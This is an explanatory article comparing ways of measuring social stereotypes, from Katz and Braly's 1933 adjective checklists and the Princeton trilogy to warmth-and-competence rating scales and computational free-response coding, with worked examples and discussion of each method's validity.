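# Measuring social stereotypes: checklists and rating scales compared with data-driven methods

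## What stereotype measures ask and how they differ

A social stereotype is a belief about what the members of a group are like, such as that elderly people are kind or that rich people are cold. Researchers distinguish stereotype content, the attributes that people associate with a group, from stereotyping processes, which are how those associations form and what triggers them.

Social psychologists have tried to measure the content of stereotypes since 1933, when Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly had Princeton students describe ethnic and national groups by picking adjectives from a list. Rating scales came later, and the best known belong to the stereotype content model (SCM), a 2002 theory in which group stereotypes vary mainly in warmth (how well-meaning a group seems) and competence (how able it seems to act on its intentions). Newer methods use computers to find stereotype content in people's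 own descriptions of groups or in published text.

Different stereotype measures do not always produce matching results. In *Stereotyping Hispanics*, Marín had a hundred university students write down traits for groups such as Mexican Americans and Germans. The traits they wrote down differed from those that students at the same university had chosen in a study using Katz and Braly's technique. Such a mismatch may mean that one method is faulty, or only that people were answering different questions.

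### Knowing a stereotype and believing it

Psychologists distinguish the cultural stereotype, which is what a person thinks society believes about a group, from the personal stereotype, which is what that person believes about the group. They separate the two because a feminist, for example, can recite the stereotype of women without accepting any of it.

*Stereotypes and Prejudice* (Devine, 1989) provides the classic evidence for the distinction. In the first of its three studies, forty white American students listed the contents of the cultural stereotype of Black people, regardless of their own beliefs, and then completed a short questionnaire on racial attitudes. Devine split them at the median score into higher-prejudice and lower-prejudice groups. The two groups' lists were similar. Poverty appeared on 80% of the higher-prejudice group's lists and 75% of the lower-prejudice group's,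 and aggression or toughness appeared on 60% of both. Two judges who read the lists could not reliably tell which group a student belonged to.

In the third study, 67 other students gave their own thoughts about Black Americans. This time the two halves differed, with 60% of the higher-prejudice half mentioning hostility or violence, compared with 9% of the lower-prejudice half.

The second contrast is firmer than the first. With about twenty students in each half, even a gap of 75% to 50% (for "athletic") was not statistically significant. Devine's lists therefore cannot show that the two halves knew the stereotype equally well, only that any difference was too small for the study to detect. The answers in the third study do not clearly show private belief either. Devine interpreted them to mean that lower-prejudice students held back stereotypical thoughts that had come to mind and wrote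 down egalitarian ones instead.

It therefore matters whose view researchers ask for, and they have chosen differently. The original SCM questionnaire asked respondents how American society views each group and told them that their personal beliefs were not of interest. This was meant partly to capture shared stereotypes and partly to reduce social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that sound respectable. Many later studies used the same scales but asked for respondents' own opinions.

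In *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map*, Findor, Lášticová and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 1,269 ethnic Slovaks to rate either the Roma, a heavily stigmatised minority, or the country's Hungarian minority, and to answer either for themselves or for most people in Slovakia. Whether participants answered for themselves or for most people affected their ratings of warmth and competence, and affected their answers about emotions and behaviour much more. The exact size of these differences is uncertain because the questionnaire was not fully equivalent across the four conditions. Findor and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat personal and cultural stereotypes as potentially separate.

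*'Society thinks they are cold and/or incompetent, but I do not'* (Kotzur, Veit and colleagues, 2020) found across three experiments that German respondents rated groups more harshly when asked for society's view than when asked for their own, but only on dimensions where the group already had a poor reputation. A group seen as kind but incapable would thus be rated as even less capable under the "society" wording, but about equally kind. Katz and Braly made a similar comparison much earlier in their follow-up study, *Racial prejudice and racial stereotypes*, in which sixty Princeton students ranked ten groups by how much they would like to associate with them. Asking for private instead of public attitudes made a significant difference only for Black people, who ranked one place higher in private.

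Kotzur and colleagues suggest measuring the cultural stereotype by averaging many people's personal views. This avoids relying on people's estimates of what others think, which tend to overstate how much prejudice others accept. But social desirability can bias reports of personal views, and averaging doesn't remove that bias. Some researchers measure both personal belief and knowledge of the cultural stereotype. Ash, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Changes and Stagnation in Contemporary Racial Stereotypes*, measured the two separately and found that the content of the stereotype of Black people had shifted overall, while its tone was, if anything, more negative than in earlier research.

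### Recognition and recall

Researchers designing a stereotype measure have to decide whose view to ask for, which groups to include, which attributes to cover, how people will answer, and how to turn the answers into a score. The list of groups matters because a dimension that separates chief executives from homeless people may not separate one ethnic minority from another. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*, used the 43 groups that Americans had most often named when earlier researchers asked them to list the groups in their society, while Devine studied only one group.

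Checklists, rating scales and free responses ask for different kinds of answers about a group such as elderly people. On a checklist, respondents mark the adjectives they think fit the group, perhaps "kind" and "stubborn", and each adjective's score is the share of respondents who marked it. On a rating scale, respondents rate the group from 1 to 5 on words such as "friendly" and "competent", and the researcher averages the ratings for each word. Americans in SCM research tend to rate elderly people as warm but not very competent. In a free response, respondents write their own words, which might include "wise", "wrinkled", "grandmother" and "sick".

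Checklists and rating scales are closed measures, in which the researcher supplies the attributes and the respondent only has to recognize that an attribute fits. Free response is an open measure and relies on recall, because the respondent has to produce the attributes. McTiernan (1977), in *A conceptual and empirical study of issues in stereotype research*, argued that recall captures the core of a personal stereotype, while a checklist samples peripheral terms that people will endorse once someone else has suggested them. Devine chose free response for a similar reason, since a printed list would have given her students cues about the knowledge she was testing.

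When researchers supply the answers, they can miss what people would otherwise have reported. Studies of how Americans classify faces of mixed Black and white ancestry long offered fixed options such as "Black", "White" and "Multiracial". When Nicolas and other researchers let participants answer freely, participants often wrote "Hispanic" or "Middle Eastern", which the earlier studies had not offered. Similarly, a scale of warmth and competence would not have recorded "wrinkled" and "sick" from the imaginary answers about elderly people.

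Omissions in recall measures are hard to interpret. Someone who does not write "incompetent" may reject the idea, may not have thought of it, or may prefer not to write it down. *Stereotyping by Omission* (Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues, 2012) reports that people do selectively withhold negative content when describing groups, above all groups they see as good on one of the two SCM dimensions and bad on the other. A rating scale at least requires an answer on the unflattering dimension. McTiernan advised using both kinds of measure.

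Researchers often call the content of free responses spontaneous, meaning only that nobody suggested the attributes to the respondents. The responses are not necessarily automatic or unconscious, since respondents are asked to describe the group and have time to choose their words.

Ratings show direction, meaning which end of a dimension a group sits at. Free responses show direction too, but they also show representativeness, meaning how much of what people say about the group concerns that dimension. Doctors and nurses, for example, would both score high on scales of warmth and competence. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021) report in *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method* that, in free text, warmth is more typical of what people say about nurses and competence is more typical of what they say about doctors.

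Averaging can erase such information. Suppose a respondent describes a group as "friendly", "religious" and "liberal". The 2022 coding scheme assigns "friendly" to sociability and the other two words to beliefs, where "religious" counts as +1 (traditional) and "liberal" as −1 (progressive). The average direction on beliefs is therefore 0. Someone who saw only that average might conclude that the respondent associates no particular beliefs with the group, although two of the three answers were about beliefs.

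### Two questions inside "theory-driven" and "data-driven"

Psychologists often divide these methods into theory-driven ones, such as scales, and data-driven ones, such as free responses. This division conflates where the dimensions come from (a theory, or patterns in what people say and do) with whether respondents give closed or open answers. Most methods are mixed. For example, a checklist can have a closed format but a data-driven vocabulary, and a researcher can code open answers with a theorist's categories.

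| Method | Where the attributes or dimensions come from | What the respondent does |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and Braly's checklist | Earlier free descriptions, which the researchers turned into a list | Closed: picks adjectives |
| Warmth and competence scales | Theory | Closed: gives ratings |
| Similarity map | People's own sense of which groups are alike; researchers then use preset scales to interpret the map | Places similar groups close together, with no attributes supplied |
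| Free response with dictionary coding | Theorists' words, which a computer expands | Open: writes descriptions |
| Free response with clustering | Patterns in the answers; researchers then name the clusters | Open: writes descriptions |

Interpreting a similarity map depends on scales that researchers choose beforehand, even though the method seems the most purely data-driven because nobody tells respondents what "similar" should mean. The map's axes have no labels, so to find out whether the main axis reflects wealth or religion, researchers correlate the groups' positions with ratings on those scales. A dimension for which they have no scale will go unnamed. Researchers used this approach to develop the ABC model, which proposes that people tell groups apart by agency (socioeconomic success), conservative or progressive beliefs, and communion (warmth).

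Dictionary coding applies researchers' dimensions to respondents' own words. Each dictionary is a list of words for one dimension, and a computer counts how many of a respondent's words are on it. Nicolas and colleagues began their dictionaries in 2021 with 341 words from existing theories, which matched only 20.2% of what a sample of Americans wrote about twenty groups. The morality list, for example, included "thief" but not "robber". Much of the gap came from missing synonyms, so the low figure doesn't prove that the theories had the wrong dimensions. But the initial vocabulary was far too small to code free text, and the team had to expand it by computer.

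Clustering starts with the answers and groups words of similar meaning. In the 2022 study, two of the researchers still had to read the most typical words in each cluster and agree on a name, often one familiar from existing theories.

### How a computer compares words

To group words by meaning, a computer needs to represent their meanings numerically. A word embedding does this with a list of numbers based on the contexts in which a word appears. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to be related. For example, "liberal" and "democrat" both appear near "political" and "government", while "short" usually does not.

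A toy version needs only two numbers per word. Let the first stand for how often the word appears near political terms and the second for how often it appears near terms for size. Say "liberal" is (4, 1), "democrat" is (8, 1) and "short" is (1, 5). On a sheet of graph paper each pair is an arrow from the origin, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers, add the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows multiplied together:

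- "liberal" and "democrat": (4 × 8 + 1 × 1) / (√17 × √65) ≈ 0.99
- "liberal" and "short": (4 × 1 + 1 × 5) / (√17 × √26) ≈ 0.43

The arrow for "democrat" is almost twice as long as the one for "liberal", but the calculation uses only their directions. The result can range from −1 to 1. In real embeddings, a program learns many more numbers per word from billions of words of news or web text, and no single number has a meaning as clear as "near political terms".

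Words with high cosine similarity share a topic but do not necessarily share a meaning. In an example from Nicolas and colleagues, "religious" scores 0.82 for closeness to the beliefs dimension and "liberal" scores 0.75, although the two words count as opposite ends of it. Words that describe people are also generally similar to one another. When the same team averaged the embeddings of all the words in each of their dictionaries, warmth and competence had a similarity of 0.896, although the SCM treats them as distinct dimensions. A cosine is therefore informative mainly when compared with others from the same set of words.

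### Benchmarks and validity

Researchers often check a new method against an old one, using the human measure as the benchmark. If a computer analysis of news text ranks groups in about the same order as survey respondents do, it scores well. Researchers can test language models the same way. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, for instance, compares the adjectives that models associate with speakers of African American English to those that Princeton students chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951.

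A benchmark score is meaningful only if the benchmark is valid. A measure has construct validity if it measures what its makers intend. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on tests for language models, lists the usual ways to check this. A test has face validity if it looks right, and content validity if it covers all the important parts of the subject. A rating scale with no item on health or appearance may lack content validity if those things are part of how people see a group. A test has convergent validity if its results correlate with those of other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they correlate less strongly with those of tests of something else.

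Convergent validity assumes that somebody has already validated the older test. Two measures can also agree because they share a fault or a format, and there is evidence from outside psychology that format matters. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 tests and looked at which tests ranked the models alike. In the part of the analysis that compared formats, a shared way of answering and scoring (coefficient 0.275) predicted agreement better than a shared subject did (0.138).

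BBQ is a test meant to detect social bias in language models. One question describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym, and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A wrong answer may reflect a stereotype or poor reasoning. In one comparison of tests, accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

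The same problem arises in stereotype research, although these figures come from language models and do not carry over to survey respondents. Two rating scales may correlate partly because some people avoid the ends of any scale. The 2021 dictionary study compared its coded free responses with ratings of the same groups. Agreement between them could support the word lists for warmth and competence, but not those for health or appearance, which the ratings did not cover. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a personal stereotype and a cultural one may differ even when both measures work well.

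A measure that predicts something outside the questionnaire, such as how people treat members of a group, has stronger support than one that only matches another questionnaire. Psychologists call the ability to predict such outcomes criterion validity.

Changes in a person's answers over time also limit how well any two methods can agree about that person. Garcia-Marques, Santos and Mackie (2006), in *Stereotypes*, measured the same people's stereotypes twice over a few weeks and found only low to moderate stability. Comparisons between methods are therefore safer with averages over many respondents.

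## Adjective checklists, 1933 to the present

To build their checklist, Katz and Braly had 25 students describe ethnic and national groups in their own words, then drew 84 adjectives and short phrases from the answers, including "superstitious", "lazy", "musical" and "loyal to family ties". In 1932 they gave the list to 100 male Princeton undergraduates and asked about ten groups: Americans, English, Irish, Italians, Germans, Jews, Chinese, Japanese, Turks and African Americans (whom the questionnaire called "Negroes"). For each group, students marked the words that seemed typical and then chose the five most typical, which the main results concern.

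Many later researchers also limited the number of traits, although Katz and Braly had given no particular argument for doing so. Gallagher (2021), in *Causal Heterogeneity in Social Essentialism*, reviewed 107 papers that used adjective checklists and found that 59% of the studies capped the final number of traits. Requiring exactly five traits forces respondents to choose five even if they have no stereotype of the group, and to leave out most of a rich one.

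Katz and Braly found the agreement among the students striking. Many students described Turks as cruel, for example, though few can have known any. If they had been reporting only their own encounters, their descriptions should have varied with the people each had met. Katz and Braly concluded that the agreement was too high to come from personal contact alone, and that the students had absorbed many of these descriptions from the culture around them. However, the students could have agreed on the descriptions without believing them.

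### Measuring agreement

To measure agreement, researchers count how many traits it takes, starting with the most popular, to account for half of all the choices people made about a group. This count is called the distinctiveness score, and a low score means that people tended to choose the same few traits.

Suppose 61 people choose five traits each for some group. They make 305 choices, so the target is half of that, 152.5. If 50 people choose "musical", 40 "passionate", 30 "talkative", 20 "artistic" and 15 "loud", the running total goes 50, 90, 120, 140, 155. The first four traits fall 12.5 choices short of the target, and the fifth has 15 choices, so the score is 4 + 12.5/15, or about 4.8.

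If all 61 people chose the same five traits, the score would be 2.5. If they spread their choices evenly over all 84 traits, each trait would receive about 3.6 choices and the score would be 42.

Madon and colleagues (2001), in *Ethnic and National Stereotypes*, reported scores of 6.7 for Italians and 40.3 for Turks. Their respondents evidently shared a picture of Italians and almost none of Turks. But 40.3 is higher than random picking should produce. Sixty-one people picking at random would typically score about 26, because by luck they would choose some words seven or eight times and others not at all.

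Blank answers are one possible explanation. If some people skip a group while the target stays at 152.5, it takes more traits to reach the target. When Bergsieker and colleagues surveyed a later Princeton sample, students skipped Turks more than any other group. A high score can therefore mean that people hold conflicting stereotypes of a group or that they have none to report.

The score also doesn't reflect which words people chose. A group could keep the same score for decades while every word in its stereotype changed, so researchers studying change have to look at the words as well.

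### Repeating the study

Gustave Gilbert repeated the study with 333 Princeton students in 1950, and Marvin Karlins, Thomas Coffman and Gary Walters did so with 150 in 1967. Psychologists call the three studies the Princeton trilogy. Madon and colleagues used the original list again in the first of their two studies. The best-known trend concerns African Americans, and two words show how steep it was:

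| Study (year of publication) | Chose "superstitious" | Chose "lazy" |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and Braly (1933) | 84% | 75% |
| Gilbert (1951) | 41% | 31% |
| Karlins and colleagues (1969) | 13% | 26% |
| Madon and colleagues (2001) | 1.7% | 12.1% |

The share of participants choosing "lazy" fell by 44 percentage points between the first two studies but by only five between the next two, while the share choosing "superstitious" kept falling. By the last study, only 1.7% chose "superstitious", which is one person in a sample of about sixty.

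Gilbert thought that stereotypes were fading. Karlins and colleagues disagreed, because their students had replaced many of the old words with new ones and agreed on those instead. The table cannot show who was right, because it includes only two words, both of which were popular in 1932. A word that starts at 84% cannot rise much, and anyone who tracks only the most popular words from the first survey will tend to find a decline.

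Bergsieker and colleagues made a fuller comparison at Princeton. They gave 135 undergraduates (75 in 2000 and 60 in 2007) the same 84 words in the same order and asked about all ten groups. For each group, they compared the ten most often chosen adjectives with the earlier top tens using Cohen's kappa, which equals 1 for identical lists and 0 for a match no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.51 for European groups and 0.32 for non-European ones. For African Americans and Turks, the two groups that students had described most negatively in 1932, the match with earlier lists was not reliably better than chance.

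They also tracked how favourable each stereotype was. The method, which Karlins and colleagues had used before them, gives every adjective a rating from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable) and averages the ratings over all the choices that make up a group's stereotype. If 30 students chose a word rated −1.5 and 20 chose a word rated 1, the group would score (30 × −1.5 + 20 × 1) / 50 = −0.5. These are some of the results:

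| Group | 1932 | 1950 | 1967 | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| Germans | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Japanese | 0.69 | −0.13 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| African Americans | −0.76 | −0.38 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Turks | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.66 | 0.20 |

The scores change plausibly in response to events. The score for Japanese people fell sharply in the survey after the Second World War and had recovered by 1967. The 1932 scores also have outside support, as they correlate at 0.88 with the students' order of preference in *Racial prejudice and racial stereotypes*. That order resembled the rankings other investigators had obtained, although the Princeton students put Jews somewhat lower and Japanese people somewhat higher.

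Changes in the student body do not seem to explain this pattern. Princeton's earlier samples were male and mostly white, and by 2000 about half the students were women and about a third were not white. But when Bergsieker and colleagues kept only the 42 white men in their sample, they still found lower scores for Americans, little change for European groups and higher scores for non-European ones.

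An overall favourability score can still mislead, because it combines every kind of trait. Bergsieker and colleagues scored warmth and competence separately. They had nine experts on stereotyping sort the adjectives into warmth, competence or neither, then made a few adjustments after 84 students had judged the same words. Between 1932 and 1967 the overall score for African Americans rose from −0.76 to 0.07, as students chose more favourable words for traits other than competence. The competence score hardly changed, going from −1.27 to −1.12.

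### Devine and Elliot's objections

Patricia Devine and Andrew Elliot challenged the idea that racial stereotypes were fading in *Are Racial Stereotypes Really Fading?* (1995). They objected that the trilogy's instructions were ambiguous, that nobody had measured how prejudiced the students were, and that the adjective list was out of date.

The word "typical" is ambiguous. A student who marks "lazy" as typical of a group may be reporting either a personal belief or knowledge of the cultural stereotype, which Devine (1989) had distinguished. The falling percentages could therefore mean that students had stopped believing the stereotype but still knew it as well as ever.

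Without a measure of prejudice, researchers cannot say whose answers changed. A drop from 75% to 31% might mean that students of all kinds had become less willing to choose "lazy", or that Princeton was admitting more students who had never believed the stereotype.

The list matters because students can choose only from what is on it. Poverty and "athletic" were common answers in Devine's 1989 study, but Katz and Braly's list has no entry for either. If a stereotype shifted towards content missing from the list, it would appear to be fading when measured with that list.

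Devine and Elliot then updated the adjectives, measured prejudice among students at the University of Wisconsin, and asked them about both the cultural stereotype of Black people and their own beliefs. The students described a consistent, negative cultural stereotype, and those high and low in prejudice did not differ in their knowledge of it. According to Gallagher's summary, the personal beliefs they reported were markedly more positive. Devine and Elliot concluded that the trilogy had measured personal beliefs all along, and that the decline it found was weak evidence of whether people still knew the stereotype.

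This is a convincing account of how a negative stereotype could survive while its old vocabulary fell out of use. It is less secure as a claim about what students had in mind in 1932, because the answers of Wisconsin students sixty years later are indirect evidence at best. Devine and Elliot also studied the stereotype of only one group, so their result may not apply to stereotypes of the Irish or the Japanese.

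"Personal belief" is also not quite the right name for what earlier students reported. According to Bergsieker and colleagues, many people in the early 1930s feared losing status if they spoke well of stigmatized groups, whereas students today have strong reasons not to speak badly of them. The 1932 answers may therefore overstate private hostility and the recent ones understate it. Both errors would make the decline in the table look steeper than the change in private beliefs.

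Modern students still understand the old words on the list. In a pilot test by Bergsieker and colleagues, over 90% of Princeton undergraduates knew every adjective except "stolid". However, the list doesn't cover newer stereotype content.

In their second study, Madon and colleagues added more than 300 attributes to improve coverage. Respondents could now report many beliefs that no word on the 1932 list described, but they had to notice each old word among hundreds of new ones. Madon and colleagues also changed how people responded, so the percentages from the second study are not comparable with those from the first or with the trilogy's. A trait may score higher in the second study because of the wider choice of words, the new response format or both. The second study can identify content that the old list missed, but it cannot extend the trend lines for "lazy" and "superstitious".

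In the most recent follow-up, which adopted Devine and Elliot's recommendations, Ash and colleagues found that people with egalitarian values varied more in the traits they selected. If some respondents choose the same familiar traits while others choose many different ones, the distinctiveness score for the whole sample will rise, and the stereotype may seem to be weakening for everybody.

The trilogy shows that students stopped choosing certain words and that the descriptions they were willing to give of non-European groups became more favourable, but it does not show that stereotypes faded. Researchers have asked separately about the cultural stereotype only for African Americans, and people continued to report a negative one.

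### Leaving out the negative

Bergsieker and colleagues argue that students' reports changed because people stopped mentioning the unflattering parts of stereotypes and kept mentioning the flattering parts. In their account, people rarely reverse an unflattering stereotype, for example by starting to call a group clever that they used to call stupid.

They first tested the idea on descriptions of individuals. In one experiment, 120 students read about a fellow student called Pat, who came across as intelligent and kind, as only one of these, or as neither. The students rated how likely they would be to make various remarks about Pat to a casual acquaintance. They preferred "smart" to "smart but mean" when Pat was intelligent but unkind, and "nice" to "nice but stupid" when Pat was kind but unintelligent. They showed no such preference for the partial description when Pat had neither quality.

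In another experiment, students described Pat either only for themselves, for a friend or for acquaintances, and judges rated how much information each description contained. For an intelligent but unkind Pat, the score for leaving out warmth (on a scale from 1 to 6) was 2.23 in private descriptions and 3.56 in those for acquaintances, while the score for leaving out competence barely differed. Students who addressed acquaintances also said they worried more about seeming judgmental or gossipy. This worry statistically accounted for the effect of the audience, while worry about accuracy did not.

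If the same idea is right, stereotypes of groups should become neutral on the dimension where they were negative and stay the same on the dimension where they were positive. On average, they did. The two groups that students had described as incompetent in 1932, African Americans and Turks, both scored zero for competence in 2000–2007, which means that no word about competence was among the adjectives most often chosen for them. The seven groups that students had described as cold averaged −0.63 for warmth in 1932 and 0.16 in 2000–2007.

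Individual groups fit the theory less neatly. African Americans' warmth score was 0.45 in 1932 and had also fallen to zero by 2000–2007, although under the theory flattering content should survive. The Irish began with one of the highest competence scores, 1.32, but it had disappeared by 1950. A few such cases matter because there are only nine groups besides Americans.

A dimension that scores zero has dropped out of the most popular answers, but some respondents may still be choosing words from it. To treat all four surveys alike, Bergsieker and colleagues counted only a group's top five adjectives plus any that at least 20% of the students chose, so a word that one student in eight chose could add nothing to the score. "Lazy" was about that common in Madon and colleagues' sample, at 12.1%.

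The five-trait limit could also explain the whole pattern. Students who think of Germans mainly as efficient may fill their five places with words about competence and have no room left for "cold". To check this, Bergsieker and colleagues had 165 other Princeton students rate the ten groups on the usual SCM scales, which don't make traits compete for places. Another 258 students saw only the adjectives from the checklist, without the name of the group, and rated how warm and competent such a group sounded. Across the nine groups other than Americans, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.95 for warmth and 0.94 for competence, so the limit does not seem to have distorted the overall picture much.

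The scale did capture information that the checklist missed. Germans scored zero for warmth on the checklist, but students who had to rate them gave them 2.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, a little below the midpoint. The two methods also gave different results for Americans. Anonymous readers of the adjectives for Americans thought the group sounded rather cold (3.58 out of 7), while students who rated Americans by name gave them one of the higher warmth scores (3.56 out of 5).

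None of this establishes why the unflattering words disappeared from the group stereotypes. The experiments with Pat show that people withhold negative information about an individual they have just read about. Bergsieker and colleagues did not vary the audience when participants described groups, partly because they expected people worried about seeming prejudiced to censor themselves even in private. They accept that some of the change may reflect a real decline in prejudice, and the checklist cannot distinguish a belief someone has dropped from one they keep to themselves.

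### Building a new list

In Gallagher's review, 48% of the checklist studies used Katz and Braly's adjectives, and more than half of those used them unchanged. Katz and Braly called their list one of racial characteristics, but researchers have since applied checklists to occupations, sexual orientations and religions. Some have used the Princeton trilogy's adjectives to test AI language models.

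Gallagher set out to make a list of adjectives in current English that would suit many kinds of groups. First, 259 students at Northwestern University wrote down adjectives for various groups. Gallagher added words that often appeared in the same sentences as mentions of those groups in about 14.6 million Reddit posts and 7.6 million Twitter posts from 2019. After dropping groups that people rarely discussed online, and words that described fixed physical features or seemed not to apply to people, Gallagher had 383 adjectives for 52 groups. Removing synonyms left 213 adjectives.

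Online text was useful but sometimes ambiguous. "Secretaries" had to be excluded because most of the posts were about foreign ministers and other officials. "Racist" appeared near mentions of every racial and ethnic group in the study, but a sentence containing both "racist" and "Black people" may be about racism against Black people. In the students' own descriptions, where the meaning was clear, "racist" was a common answer only for white people.

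Next, 308 people recruited online each considered eight or nine of the groups and marked every adjective they associated with each one. Gallagher kept the 182 words that at least 15% of respondents had chosen for at least one group. A computer then removed words one at a time, each time choosing the word whose removal would leave the list most evenly suited to all 52 groups. It could not remove the most characteristic words for each group. The final list of 70 includes "athletic", "lazy", "privileged", "misunderstood" and "hardworking".

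Gallagher checked the list by asking the same people how warmly they felt towards each group. Those who felt warmer chose more positive adjectives, and this held for the 70 words as well as for the full 213. This result supports using the list to measure how positive a stereotype is, but it does not establish that the 70 words capture what people think each group is like, since a list of vague compliments and insults might produce the same result.

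The 15% rule also removed words such as "terrorist", "illegal", "stupid" and "creepy". "Terrorist" was one of the adjectives that appeared most often near mentions of Muslims in the online posts, but too few raters chose it for any group. Perhaps few people hold the association, and many of the posts were disputing it. But if raters were holding back, as the findings of Bergsieker and colleagues on omission suggest they might, their reticence has shaped the list, and future respondents won't be able to choose the word.

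When raters could add words, only 9% did so for any group. Gallagher takes this as a sign of good coverage, but it is a weak one, because thinking of a missing word takes more effort than ticking the ones provided, and someone who has just ticked a dozen may feel finished. Studies that compare checklists with free responses from the same people give a better test. Only about 20% of the checklist studies in the review let people add adjectives, and only two analysed what they added.

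Despite these problems, checklists are quick, and deciding yes or no about each word is easier than rating it. Researchers can reuse a list and the ratings of its words across studies. They can also examine which words people choose together. Gallagher's raters who chose "emotional" for lesbian women were much more likely to also choose "powerful" for them, but there was no such link for gay men. "Emotional" may therefore mean different things for different groups, which an average score for each word would not show.

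The greatest strength of checklists is that they allow comparison over time, provided the list stays the same. Scales of warmth and competence did not exist in 1932, and researchers can no longer ask that year's students to describe groups in their own words. Because later researchers kept the same 84 words, they could track "lazy" over almost seventy years and see the reputation of the Japanese fall and recover. The wording of the question also needs to stay the same. Of the studies Gallagher reviewed, 53% asked for personal beliefs and 13% asked for the cultural stereotype. A difference between results from these two kinds of study may be due entirely to the question rather than to change over time.

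The same fixed list misses change when a stereotype shifts to traits not on the list, but replacing the list interrupts the time series. Gallagher's 70 adjectives include "lazy" but not "superstitious", so a researcher who adopts them can continue only the trend for "lazy". A researcher could continue both trends by adding new words to the original 84 and reporting results for the old words separately. Even then, respondents choosing five traits from a longer list would have less reason to pick any of the old ones, so the researcher would also need to give some respondents the original list alone.

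## Rating scales for warmth and competence

Katz and Braly could record stereotypes but not predict them, because they had no theory of why students called one group lazy and another intelligent. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues proposed a theory that could predict them. They reasoned that anyone who meets a stranger needs to know whether the stranger means well (warmth) and can act on those intentions (competence), and that people ask the same about groups.

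Fiske and colleagues argued that many stereotypes combine praise on one dimension with an insult on the other, and that the praise can help keep a group at a disadvantage. For example, calling housewives kind rewards them for a subordinate role, and calling Jewish people clever can feed a conspiracy theory about their power. Social psychologists had previously treated prejudice mostly as general dislike, so a flattering stereotype seemed to indicate that prejudice was absent.

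In the theory, a group's stereotype depends on its perceived status and on whether it seems to compete with the rest of society. People tend to assume that success reflects ability, so a high-status group should seem competent. They also suspect the intentions of rivals, so a competitive group should seem cold. Competition includes drawing on shared resources, which is why the theory counts welfare recipients as competitors. The two factors give four combinations, each with its own emotion:

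| Perceived position | Stereotype | Predicted emotion | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High status, not competitive | Warm and competent | Admiration | One's own group, close allies |
| Low status, not competitive | Warm but not competent | Pity | Elderly people, disabled people |
| High status, competitive | Competent but not warm | Envy | Rich people, Asian people |
| Low status, competitive | Neither | Contempt | Welfare recipients, poor people |

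The prediction about status would have failed if people had reported that society sees the rich as incompetent and thinks they inherited their money or cheated to get it.

### From a list of groups to a map

An SCM study begins by asking people which groups their society contains. In preliminary work, Fiske and colleagues had chosen the groups themselves, so critics could accuse them of picking groups that fitted the theory. For the first main study, they asked 31 people in Massachusetts to list the types of people that society puts into groups, but still added a few groups themselves, such as feminists. For the second, they kept the groups that at least 15% of a new set of people named. They also asked separately about low-status groups and about the groups people belonged to.

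Respondents then rated how society views each group, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). In the second study, the words for warmth were "friendly", "well-intentioned", "trustworthy", "warm", "good-natured" and "sincere". The words for competence were "competent", "confident", "capable", "efficient", "intelligent" and "skillful". The status questions were about the group's jobs and economic success. One of the competition questions was whether special breaks for the group would make things harder for "people like me".

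All the trait words are favourable. Fiske and colleagues tried unfavourable ones but dropped them because respondents did not use them consistently across groups. A low warmth score therefore means respondents think society doesn't see the group as friendly or sincere, but it doesn't distinguish a group seen as aloof from one seen as cruel.

The researchers average the ratings over words and respondents, so that each group becomes a single point on a graph of warmth against competence. To find clusters, they start with every group as its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. Merging elderly people with disabled people adds little, while merging both with rich people adds a lot. The researchers stop just before the first merger that causes a large jump in spread, though deciding what counts as large takes some judgement. A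 second procedure then assigns each group to one of the remaining clusters.

Studies of this kind usually have about 30 adults name groups and 60 to 100 rate them, according to Fiske's slides for the migration research network KNOMAD, *Stereotyping Immigrants Inequality & Conflict* (2017).

### The 2002 results

In the second study, 148 students at the University of Massachusetts each rated about half of 25 groups. Fiske and colleagues left out drug dealers, whose warmth score of 1.45 was far below any other, and found five clusters among the remaining 24 groups. In a later study, 55 students rated how the same groups made their own group feel, in society's view, also from 1 to 5. The table combines the two sets of results:

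| Cluster | Competence | Warmth | Strongest emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people, educated people, Jews, men, professionals, rich people | 4.29 | 3.23 | Admiration (2.82), envy (2.58) |
| Disabled people, elderly people, people with intellectual disabilities | 2.28 | 3.73 | Pity (3.66) |
| Homeless people, poor people, welfare recipients | 1.97 | 2.42 | Pity (3.39), contempt (2.50) |
| Christians, middle-class people, students, white people, women | 3.78 | 3.79 | Admiration (2.72) |
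| Black people, blue-collar workers, gay men, Hispanics, Muslims, Native Americans, young people | 3.16 | 3.14 | None above 2.06 |

The emotions mostly fit the theory. The exception is the poorest cluster, which attracted more contempt than any other but even more pity.

"Cold" is a strong word for the first cluster, whose warmth score of 3.23 is above the midpoint of the scale and close to that of the nondescript last cluster. Fiske and colleagues point out, however, that the competent but cold groups scored lower on warmth than the warm groups in all nine comparisons across their studies. So rich people and professionals reliably seem less warm than elderly people, but respondents didn't necessarily describe them as unfriendly. Mixed stereotypes were common but in the minority, with nine of the 24 groups falling into the two mixed clusters.

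A group's middling ratings can hide two opposite stereotypes. In the first study, Black professionals were in the same cluster as rich people, while poor Black people were in the same cluster as poor white people and welfare recipients. Respondents who rate "Black people" as a whole may be averaging the two stereotypes. Fiske and colleagues could not tell whether the middling ratings of gay men and Muslims also combined opposite stereotypes, or whether people had no clear stereotype of them.

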